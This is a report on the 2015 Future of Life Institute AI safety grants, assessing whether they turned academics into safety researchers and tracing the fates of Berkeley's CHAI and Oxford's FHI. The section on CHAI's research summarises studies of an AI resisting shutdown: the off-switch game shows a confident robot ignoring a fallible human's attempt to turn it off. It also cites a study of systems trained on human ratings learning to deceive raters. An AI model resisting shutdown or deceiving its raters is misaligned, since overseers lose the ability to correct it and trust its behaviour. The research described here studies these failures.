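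- Established academics: Alex Aiken, Stefano Ermon and Percy Liang (Stanford); André Platzer and Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon); Peter Asaro (The New School); Vincent Conitzer (Duke); Tom Dietterich (Oregon State); Seth Herd (Colorado); Fuxin Li (Georgia Tech); David Parkes (Harvard); Heather Roff (Denver); Francesca Rossi (Padua); Benjamin Rubinstein (Melbourne); Stuart Russell (Berkeley); Bart Selman (Cornell); Bas Steunebrink (IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory); Moshe Vardi (Rice); Wendell Wallach (Yale); Daniel Weld (Washington); Adrian Weller (Cambridge); Michael Wellman (Michigan); Michael Wooldridge (Oxford); Brian Ziebart (Illinois at Chicago).
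- University centres: Nick Bostrom (the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre); Owain Evans (FHI).
- Independent organisations: Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace (MIRI); Owen Cotton-Barratt (Centre for Effective Altruism); Seth Baum (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute); Anna Salamon (Center for Applied Rationality); Jacob Steinhardt (SPARC, a summer programme).
- Students and independent researchers: Paul Christiano (Berkeley); Ramana Kumar (Cambridge); Michael Webb (Stanford); Long Ouyang and Kaj Sotala (both through Theiss Research).

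Several of these classifications are debatable. FLI listed Evans only under the University of Oxford, but he worked at FHI. It listed Steinhardt under Stanford, where he was a doctoral student, but his grant paid for a summer programme that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran for gifted high-school students. Christiano and Webb were also doctoral students, and Kumar was just finishing his doctorate. Theiss Research is a nonprofit that administers grants for scientists, and FLI had offered to help applicants find such an organisation if they needed one.

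Wallach and Steunebrink are counted as established academics, but their place in the group is doubtful. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, was to run Wallach's workshops, and Steunebrink worked at a specialist laboratory, not in a university department. Without these two, the group has 22 awards and 54 percent of the money. If they stay and Evans, Christiano, Kumar and Webb are added because all four were at universities, the group has 28 awards and 65 percent of the money.

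The share that went to dedicated safety institutions depends on how strictly one defines them. Among the independent organisations, only MIRI existed chiefly to reduce the risks from AI, and its two awards came to $299,310, less than 5 percent of the total. The others had wider purposes, such as studying every kind of global catastrophe or promoting effective altruism.

In a rough count in 2017, Open Philanthropy identified eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, and listed the grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC separately. That makes ten, compared with the 13 awards in the table that didn't go to established academics. Open Philanthropy didn't name the eight, so the two counts may not cover the same recipients.

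The joint centre affects the division of the money more than any of these doubtful cases does. Established academics received about three-fifths of the money if the centre is included in the total, and about three-quarters if it is not. The centre received $1.5 million, about nine times the average award to an established academic. That was the most a centre could request under one published version of the call, though another version set the limit at $2 million.

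The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes the joint centre as a collaboration between Oxford and Cambridge led by Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The centre was to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt before AI surpassed human abilities in most areas. The largest award in the round thus went to people who already worked on the problem full time.

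Even the established academics differed in how far their projects departed from earlier work. Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool he had developed, to systems that include AI. The tool had already helped to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Wellman wanted to study how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets. Neither researcher had to take a position on superintelligence to do this work.

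Russell's project was closer to the narrow worry about losing control. It received $342,727, the largest project grant, to study how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, and how much harm might follow if a capable machine had the wrong objective. Open Philanthropy listed it among the projects it was glad to see funded, along with two others on the same question, by Evans at FHI and Christiano, who was still a student. Russell already shared this worry, and he was the only established academic of the three.

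## Did the 2015 grants turn established academics into safety researchers?

In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, the Open Philanthropy Project published an update on its own contribution to the round. This seems to be the only assessment of the round, and the people who wrote it had helped to run the round or pay for it. They considered which projects were worth funding and which would have happened anyway, but not whether any particular professor had become a safety researcher.

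### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Staff sorted many of the 37 projects into groups:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgment in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded itself, some of which might well have happened anyway |
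| 8 | Projects by people or organisations in the effective altruism community, who were somewhat likely to do similar work with or without the round |
| 2 | The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme SPARC, both probably valuable and both later funded by Open Philanthropy directly |

The groups add up to 29 at most, so at least eight projects got no verdict. Staff mostly avoided naming projects because they did not want to damage anyone's reputation with a rough impression, so outsiders can't tell which professors were in which group, or whether the projects left out went badly.

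Staff gave clearly favourable judgments of thirteen projects, about a third of the total, for their value to the field or their promise. They said they had relatively low confidence in these judgments because they had not evaluated the projects in depth. The authors had played a part in the round, FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and the assessment praised a workshop organised by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. These ties would normally push an assessment towards praise, which makes its lukewarm tone more believable.

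The verdict on the effective altruism projects weakens the case for simply giving the money to people who already cared about safety. They were the most likely to work on it, but also the most likely to do so without FLI's funding. A grant to a professor who would otherwise have worked on something else could in principle change more, though the professor might take the money and do that other work anyway.

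Staff also read the first-year reports of the eight projects that had probably depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is a reasonable record for small research grants, but first-year reports describe progress on the proposed work and can't show whether the researchers will still be interested when the money runs out.

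### Forty-three papers and 87 workshops

Open Philanthropy repeated the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, as a rough indication of how many researchers had encountered safety ideas. FLI's archive page for the programme also lists 43 publications, presumably the same ones, but some are not peer-reviewed papers. They include a MIRI working paper, an FHI technical report and a technical report from 2013, two years before the first grant.

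Judging by the authors' names, roughly a dozen of the 43 came from the grants to MIRI, FHI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and about 30 from the grants to established academics. Several of the academics' papers appeared at conferences in January and February 2016, although most projects had started only in September 2015. Conferences review papers months in advance, so the researchers must have done much of this work before the grants could have changed their plans.

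The count of workshops is even looser, since FLI's record of grantees' talks includes panels at blockchain workshops in Hong Kong and Sydney. But a few of the events brought together people who had rarely worked with each other. In June 2016 Steinhardt ran a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a major academic conference. His co-organisers were Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and two MIRI researchers. Dietterich thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around the workshop's questions, and Open Philanthropy judged that the event had helped build the field.

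That same summer, MIRI and FHI hosted a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including Dietterich, Rossi, Russell and Selman. Professors with FLI grants were discussing corrigibility and machine values with the small community that had worried about these problems for years, and such discussions would have been unusual in 2014.

### Possible effects on public money

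The grants might also have changed what much larger funders paid for. Russell urged, and may have persuaded, the National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, but it was not sure that the grant round had played any part. If the letter was the reason, the credit belongs to the Puerto Rico conference, which took place before anyone had applied for a grant.

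The evidence about DARPA is weaker. The agency started a programme on explainable AI, which aims to make systems whose decisions people can understand. FLI had funded Veloso to work on the same problem a year earlier. Open Philanthropy thought the programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around the grant round, but it had no specific information about a causal link. DARPA also had its own reasons to start the programme, because machine learning systems were becoming harder to understand just as the military wanted to use more of them.

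Staff came to think that academics such as Russell could influence NSF and DARPA funding calls somewhat more than staff had expected. This favours working with senior professors, though doing so does not require giving each of them a grant. Staff also thought that newspapers had become somewhat more accurate and sympathetic about AI risk, but could not say how large the change was or how much the round had contributed. They thought their own money had probably added little to these wider benefits, since FLI would have held the round without it.

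### Four professors after the grant

Nobody seems to have followed the grantees' careers systematically. Papers, laboratory pages and biographies still reveal a good deal about the better-known ones.

**Stuart Russell** kept working on AI safety after the grant, but he had started before it. His project's most influential paper was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose first author was his doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The paper describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore does best by learning what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down the reward and the machine pursues it, even if the designer got it wrong.

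In spring 2016 Russell also taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI with two Berkeley colleagues, and his new centre opened that summer. The grant surely helped him work faster, but it can't have converted him, since he was already warning colleagues about advanced AI in 2014.

**Tom Dietterich** is a harder case. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), an FLI profile with later additions, describes his $200,000 project on "unknown unknowns". A classifier that has learned a thousand kinds of object will usually assign anything new to one of them. Dietterich's team wanted the system to recognise when an object was unfamiliar and respond cautiously, for example by pulling a car over.

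Much of the first year's work was on anomaly detection, the general problem of finding unusual data. The team refined an existing algorithm and rebuilt its benchmark data sets, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft of a journal article. This could be considered the laboratory's normal work, but the team also tested how standard classifiers handled objects from entirely new categories. With more training data, one kind of classifier became more confident that the new objects belonged to familiar categories. A neural network trained on small photographs had similar trouble with images from a computer game.

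The team later found a method with a guarantee. It starts with labelled examples of familiar objects and an unlabelled sample from the real world that contains some unfamiliar ones, which the team called aliens. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the sample is alien. The distribution of anomaly scores in the sample must then be a mixture:

mixed scores = (1 − *a*) × familiar scores + *a* × alien scores

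The researchers can measure the mixed scores and the familiar scores, so if they know *a*, they can solve for the alien scores without any labelled aliens. They then set an alarm threshold that catches, say, 99 percent of the aliens with high probability. The guarantee still holds if their estimate of *a* is too high, but the system will raise more false alarms. They presented the method at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning.

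This result is useful for safety and close to what Dietterich had promised. It depended heavily on expertise he already had, and he had discussed AI safety with GiveWell a year before he applied. In August 2026 Dietterich, by then an emeritus professor, still listed anomaly detection among his research subjects. The grant probably changed his research by adding a new question to his existing programme, without turning him into a safety researcher.

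**Manuela Veloso** received $200,000 to make robots explain themselves. *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016) lists her as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department at the time. Her group already had mobile robots that ran errands around campus, and its 2016 papers described how they could narrate their journeys in more or less detail. When FLI announced the awards, she said she was glad of the chance to pursue research on transparency. In 2018 she went to JPMorgan Chase to set up its AI research group. Banks also need systems that can explain their decisions, but that job would not usually be considered AI safety work.

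Stefano Ermon's work is the clearest example of research that continued along its earlier path. His $250,000 Future of Life Institute project, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, starts from the case of a self-driving car estimating whether a pedestrian will cross. Fast methods for calculating such probabilities usually don't guarantee accuracy. Ermon proposed fast methods that could also certify their answers, much as engineers certify software.

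FLI lists four papers from Stefano Ermon's project, on subjects such as hash functions for inference and exact sampling. They are technical contributions to probabilistic reasoning, which was already his subject. The Ermon Group's list of talks shows that he spoke about accuracy guarantees at MIRI's 2016 colloquium. That year the group also gave talks on sustainability and on predicting poverty from satellite images. Stanford HAI's *Stefano Ermon*, an undated profile, describes his field as probabilistic modelling, motivated by sustainability, and does not mention safety. TWIML AI's *Stefano Ermon* also lists an affiliation with Inception, which develops language models.

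Ermon did the work he had proposed, and better guarantees might make some AI systems safer. But a funder hoping to gain a long-term safety researcher would have been disappointed.

### Eight more investigators

Russell, Dietterich, Veloso and Ermon were prominent computer scientists. The table adds eight others with more varied backgrounds. The third column is based on FLI's published project summaries and results.

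| Investigator | Before the award | Work under the grant | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Co-founded a committee for robot arms control | Who is liable for harm caused by autonomous systems | Still working on rules for autonomous agents in 2017 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | Game theory and collective choice | AI systems that make plausible moral judgments | Founded a laboratory for cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon |
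| Seth Herd, Colorado | Neuroscience of motivation | Whether brain-like AI would keep its original goals | Left neuroscience for full-time alignment research, several years after the grant |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Machine learning and language | Detecting when a system's predictions can't be trusted | Directed a Stanford centre that evaluates large AI models |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | Proving that physical systems such as aircraft controls are safe | A new version of his verification tool | Combined the tool with reinforcement learning |
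| Francesca Rossi, Padua | Reasoning about preferences, with public talks on AI ethics from April 2015 | Building ethical limits into group decisions | Moved to IBM and led work on AI ethics |
| Daniel Weld, Washington | Called for planning systems that avoid harming people, in a 1994 paper with Oren Etzioni | Ethics for planning systems | Worked on explainable AI and on a search engine for scientific papers |
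| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Trading algorithms, including a June 2015 talk on AI threats to finance | How trading algorithms could destabilise markets | Continued to study AI in financial markets |

Several of these people had worked on their project's subject before FLI funded them. Wellman gave his talk on AI threats to the financial system about four weeks before FLI announced the awards. Weld had been interested in his problem for two decades. Asaro had also written about lethal robots in terms of just war theory and human rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017). FLI's money may have let all of them do more, but we can hardly credit it with drawing their attention to AI's dangers.

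Conitzer, Herd and Liang are more likely to have changed direction. Conitzer's project led him from game theory into a collaboration with philosophers and psychologists, and he wrote a magazine article about why AI got so little philosophical scrutiny. His later laboratory works on how AI systems can cooperate, which many safety researchers consider part of their field. But he might well have moved directly from game theory to that subject without FLI.

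*AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a $255,160 project on systems that fail without warning when conditions change. Liang's later work on evaluating large models is obviously related, but those models barely existed in 2015, and their arrival changed the plans of researchers everywhere. Herd made the most complete switch of the three, long after the grant ended, when alignment funding and public alarm about AI had both grown enormously.

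None of the 12 clearly went from having no interest in safety to doing lasting safety research because of the grant. But they are only half of the established academics in the round, and mostly the more famous half. Less prominent people might have changed course more readily because they had less to give up. Herd's career fits that idea, but one case can't establish it.

Other grantees were already committed to safety and did not need to be redirected. Owain Evans, for example, received his award at FHI to study how a machine could learn the preferences of people who procrastinate and make mistakes. On his website, Evans describes a broad interest in AI alignment and the risks of artificial general intelligence. He leads a team in Berkeley and has advertised places on it, starting in January 2026, through a fellowship for people newer to safety research.

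### Students

A professor might keep the same subject while a student in the lab becomes a safety researcher. FLI's records do not show which students the grants paid. The clearest sign that a student worked on a grant is a 2016 talk by Platzer's doctoral student Nathan Fulton about work the award supported. In 2018, he and Platzer published a method that used formal proofs to keep a reinforcement learning system within safe limits. This moved Platzer's verification research closer to AI than it had been in 2015.

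Hadfield-Menell's career is the best evidence for the strategy. He became a professor at MIT, where he built an alignment research group and now trains students himself. Steinhardt, who worked with Liang under the grant on a paper about estimating a system's errors without labelled data, became a professor at Berkeley and continued to work on safety. But Steinhardt was already a committed safety researcher and had won his own FLI award for a summer programme, and Hadfield-Menell studied under the most safety-minded professor in the group. Neither case shows that a student in an ordinary laboratory would become interested in safety because FLI provided 3 percent of the laboratory's money.

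Ermon's group offers a small hint in the other direction. Open Philanthropy later supported Pratyusha Kalluri, a Stanford doctoral student Ermon co-advised, through a programme for promising AI researchers. We have no evidence that the 2015 grant led to this, but it shows that a funder can support a student whose professor works mainly on other things.

### Why relabelling is hard to avoid

Academics could relabel their work without being dishonest. A professor applying to FLI in 2015 had spent years learning certain methods, writing software and building a reputation with the field's reviewers. Some of the professor's students were halfway through dissertations. Moving the laboratory to a new subject would have wasted some of this work and meant publishing less for a while, and the department would have given little credit for the change.

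The average established academic in the round received about $166,000, or $55,000 a year over three years. That is too little to justify abandoning a research programme, but enough to encourage an academic to look for a part of it that might make AI safer. Such a part often exists, and someone working on uncertainty or on robots that explain themselves can sincerely say that the work matters for safety, and would probably say so without the money.

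FLI wanted to fund research that would not otherwise happen, but its reviewers also weighed feasibility and the team's qualifications. Both are easiest to demonstrate for a project close to the applicant's earlier work, so a professor who promised a complete change of direction would have looked risky.

The funder can't easily detect the problem because only the professor has a good idea of what would have happened without the grant. A progress report can show that a team wrote papers on the agreed subject, but not that it would have written different papers otherwise. Professors can also shift money between projects. Suppose a professor planned to pay one student from an NSF grant to work on robust classifiers. If FLI pays that student instead, the NSF money can pay a second student, who may work on something unrelated to safety. The report to FLI would accurately describe the first student's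 work, but the research added by the grant would be the second student's.

After watching the projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy became "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed safety while researchers carried on with other work instead of trying to identify or solve open problems in keeping AI reliable and under control. Its staff didn't name any project or estimate how common this was, so the statement is better evidence that informed funders worried about relabelling than of how much took place.

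### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best evidence on redirecting researchers comes from medicine. Most grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for ideas that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets aside money for particular subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The economist Kyle Myers used these targeted competitions to study whether scientists change what they study to get funding. His data covered 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*.

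Myers first needed to separate the effect of winning a grant from the fact that winners tend to be better scientists. He explains in the online appendix to his paper that NIH groups applications by scientific subject when it reviews them, but by disease when it funds them. Two proposals with the same score from the same reviewers can therefore get different funding decisions because one goes to an institute with more money that year. The losing applicant's later work is then a good estimate of what the winner would have done without a grant.

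Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH wanted, so targeted grants do change what scientists work on. But *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that both effects faded after four to five years. If FLI's grants followed the same pattern, Open Philanthropy assessed them when the effect was near its peak, and the professors would have drifted back to their old subjects by about 2020.

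He then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. For each competition he knew who had applied and the amount on offer, usually $2 million to $3 million. He measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the language of their earlier abstracts with NIH's description of the subject. Scientists were most likely to apply when the subject was close to their own. He estimated the cost of moving from how much more money it took to attract scientists from further away, after allowing for the effect of how many rivals they expected to apply.

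A scientist would have to expect about $4 million, far more than NIH gives in any of its common grants, to be willing to change their research by 30 percent. Changes of this size are common in the data. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

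FLI recommended a total of $3.98 million for the 24 established academics. By Myers's estimate, that would be about enough to shift the direction of one biomedical scientist's research by 30 percent.

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty. Biomedical laboratories need expensive equipment, samples and specially trained staff, whereas a computer scientist can sometimes start on a new problem with a student and a few months of reading. The $4 million is also the amount needed to attract a scientist with no other reason to move. Someone who already finds safety interesting may need only enough money to hire help, and such people were presumably more likely to apply to FLI.

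About 300 researchers did apply, asking for an average of roughly $350,000 each. Either they could change direction for far less money than Myers's scientists, or most of them did not intend to change very much. Using his method to compare the applicants' earlier abstracts with FLI's call could help show which is true, but nobody appears to have tried. A comparison of words would still have trouble detecting relabelling, because "robust", "reliable" and "safe" have ordinary technical meanings in computer science, and a professor can add them to an abstract without changing the research.

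In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset because more productive scientists compete for these grants. This is encouraging for a funder who wants good papers on a given subject, but less so for one who wants the scientists to keep working on that subject after the money runs out.

He also noticed that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change fields. Funders pay for results, and a professor who spends a year learning a new field has few to show. FLI's grants had the same limitation, because renewal depended on yearly reports.

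### Grants that redirect nobody

A defender of the 2015 round can accept all of this and still think the money was well spent, since FLI was paying for respectability as well as research. When it announced the awards, Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Veloso was a past president, and Rossi led the organisation behind the other large general AI conference. Dietterich welcomed the grants because, he said, his association exists partly to promote responsible uses of AI (Etopia News, 2015). His presidential address at the AAAI conference in February 2016 was "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence", and in June he spoke on the same subject at a White House workshop.

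A graduate student at the AAAI conference could see that Dietterich, one of the most respected people in machine learning, considered safety a proper subject for research. It would not matter much to the student whether he had changed his own programme by 30 percent or not at all. If a few such students chose safety as a result, they could be worth more than the papers the grants paid for. They were also cheaper to influence, because Myers attributes the high cost of moving scientists to their specialisation, and a new student has barely begun to specialise.

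We can't tell how much of the respectability came from the grants. Dietterich would have been president without a grant, and he had joined the cause before he got one. Russell was already using his reputation to make the cause respectable. The open letter had cost almost nothing and included many more famous names than the grant round.

Professors could also lend their respectability to a milder worry than Musk's. In his FLI interview, Dietterich said the big risk with AI was the same as with any software: "we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing." This is close to Bostrom's worry about wrong goals, but much less alarming if you assume that people can always switch the system off and fix it. And if a field fills up with relabelled work, new students may learn that safety means whatever their professor was already doing.

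A funder in 2015 had few ways to find out which professors would take the harder problems seriously. One was to give two dozen of them modest grants and then track what they did with the money. By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff had learned enough to name, at least privately, four projects they thought were especially good for the field. They could have offered those researchers more money and let the rest go back to their other work.

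## What became of the safety centres founded inside universities?

In August 2016, before the first year of the FLI projects was over, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the University of California, Berkeley, so that Professor Stuart Russell could start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The sum was about 16 times his FLI project grant.

CHAI was still taking new doctoral students in 2025. The older Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which had about 40 staff at its peak, closed in 2024. It had failed to spend a large part of its biggest grant.

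### The Berkeley centre

Russell's founding partners were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. All already had university posts, and Selman and Wellman also had FLI project grants. At first, the new institution was largely a way to get established academics to work together on safety.

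According to Open Philanthropy, Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, but the Leverhulme money had to last ten years, and he had already found uses for most of the total or soon would. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to fund the centre in the near future. It therefore had a stronger case that the centre depended on its grant than it could make for many of the FLI projects, though the evidence is the funder's own account. Russell also had a large application pending at the National Science Foundation, and if it had succeeded, a similar centre might have opened a year or so later.

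Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so even the first year's plan depended on other donors.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the result. To spend that much, the centre needed roughly $900,000 a year on top of the average grant payment, and we can't tell whether it raised the money. The later grants suggest that the centre met the reputation condition, although Open Philanthropy had chosen the advisers who would judge it.

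Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records that in November 2019 the foundation added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. The full renewal came in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure the foundation updated in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the rate of the first grant but only a third of what Russell had hoped to spend. The three grants total $17.7 million. The last was due to run out in early 2026, so the centre is now at the stage when institutions of this kind are most vulnerable.

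The Center for Human-Compatible AI was still listing staff and students that September. Its *Our People* page lists ten faculty members, three administrators, 13 researchers and research fellows, and 20 doctoral students. Some of these people have probably left, because parts of the list are years out of date. One professor's biography, for example, describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as a future event. But seven of the eight founding professors are still there, and new doctoral students joined in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

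A centre's members do not necessarily work mainly on safety. Two of the newer faculty members use machine learning to study subjects such as health care, inequality and public health. This may be excellent research, and some of it concerns how AI affects people, but a funder who counted all ten professors as safety researchers would overestimate how much safety research the money had bought. A centre can end up with relabelled work when it adds members, just as a grant programme can when it chooses projects.

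### What the centre worked on

Much of the early research started from Russell's idea that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. In 2017 Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell published "The Off-Switch Game" with his advisers, a paper on when a robot would let a person turn it off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person stops it exactly when *U* is negative, the expected values are:

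- act at once: E[*U*]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(*U*, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person screens out the bad cases. If the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10, the expected value is 2 for acting at once and 6 for waiting. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, without anyone programming in obedience as a separate rule.

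The argument depends on the person having good judgment. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of waiting in this example falls to 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better to ignore anyone who is wrong more than 40 percent of the time. A robot that is 95 percent sure the action is good would ignore anyone who is wrong more than 5 percent of the time. A confident robot could resist being switched off even though it was trying to help, and its confidence might be misplaced.

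Later work dealt more directly with the systems that companies build. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's doctoral students, helped show how a system trained on people's ratings can learn to deceive them when it can observe more than they can. This extends the earlier concern about a person's limited judgment to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models.

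### Where the doctoral students went

The centre's list of alumni includes 15 former doctoral students and their most recent known jobs. A few may have moved since.

| Type of employer | Number | Former students |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits | 5 | Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Vael Gates and Adam Gleave (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| Large AI developers | 5 | Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
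| Universities | 3 | Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |

At least eight of the 15 had jobs in safety: the five at nonprofits, Hadfield-Menell, Shah (who joined DeepMind's technical safety team) and Toyer (who joined OpenAI's model safety team). Fisac, who studies how robots can interact safely with people, could reasonably be counted as a ninth. Gleave founded the organisation he works for, and Hendrycks directs his. None of the 12 FLI professors whose careers are easiest to follow clearly became a safety researcher because of a grant, so this looks like a much better return.

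The centre does not deserve all the credit, however. Five of the 15 had started their doctorates by 2015, before it existed. Others may have come to Berkeley because they already wanted to work on safety, and would have done so at another university. The centre also chose whom to list.

Shah's case shows what a centre can add. He started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, or getting computers to write software. By his fourth year he was convinced that AI safety was important, and he moved to CHAI. The centre gave him supervisors and colleagues in his new subject without his having to leave Berkeley or start again, though it may not have been what changed his mind. A student who made the same switch in an ordinary laboratory would have had to persuade a professor to supervise work outside the professor's field.

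CHAI has also run internships since 2017, and at least three of its interns (Erik Jenner, Michelle Li and Johannes Treutlein) later started doctorates there.

### Oxford: plenty of money, no permission to hire

FHI's supporters had worried that its money would run out in 2018. Instead, that was the year it received more than it could spend.

Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Anders Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He recalls that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years, and sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. Up to 2016, about 60 percent of its funding came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 percent from private donors and 20 percent from the insurer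 Amlin, for which it studied the risks of relying on shared catastrophe models.

After *Superintelligence* made the institute famous, money became easier to find. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which included FHI. The institute used its new financial freedom to train people. In 2018 it started a Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years to explore, and it began funding Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

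In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. According to Sandberg, much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and because of the freezes that followed.

A hiring freeze is particularly damaging to an institute with short contracts, because it can't replace the people who leave when their contracts end. FHI usually offered two or three years, since Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and it extended the contracts of only about 30 percent of the people it hired. If 40 people have three-year contracts with evenly staggered start dates, about 13 contracts end each year, and at that rate of extension about nine people leave. FHI's actual decline was roughly this size. Ough, a journalist, reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024) that the number of staff had fallen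 to its 2017 level by June 2022.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Two accounts of the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

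Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) describe many administrative obstacles. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts. Part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The university found it too difficult to accept the donation, so the expansion never happened.

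But FHI was also difficult for the university to work with. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system, travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's forgotten SIM card. Each problem was trivial, but the faculty's administrators had to deal with them for an institute that had grown larger than the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator before he helped to start a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that during his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned, and argued in a letter to Bostrom that the director had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg concedes much of this. He thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound to other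 parts of Oxford.

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side. The chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed, and the university answered a long list of questions by repeating its short statement. This makes criticism from former insiders such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cotton-Barratt especially valuable, since they had no obvious reason to flatter the faculty.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university denied any link between the email and the institute's closure. The email can't have caused the hiring freeze, which began more than two years before he published it. But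 it may well have made the institute harder to save, because Bostrom, its director, could not contact his colleagues for months while its future was in doubt.

Most of the conflict would probably have arisen even between reasonable people. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. A philosophy faculty also hires slowly because it expects a new colleague to teach for decades, whereas FHI wanted to employ a computer scientist or a biologist for two years and see what happened. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger centre in the same faculty with similarly broad interests, had outlived FHI by the time Ough wrote. He considered it less eccentric, and its work easier for academics to recognise as research. The faculty could evidently house an unusual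 centre, but perhaps only one that gave up some of the freedom that had led donors to choose FHI.

Senior staff considered several options, including moving to the physics department or an Oxford college, or leaving the university altogether. They hesitated partly because they valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

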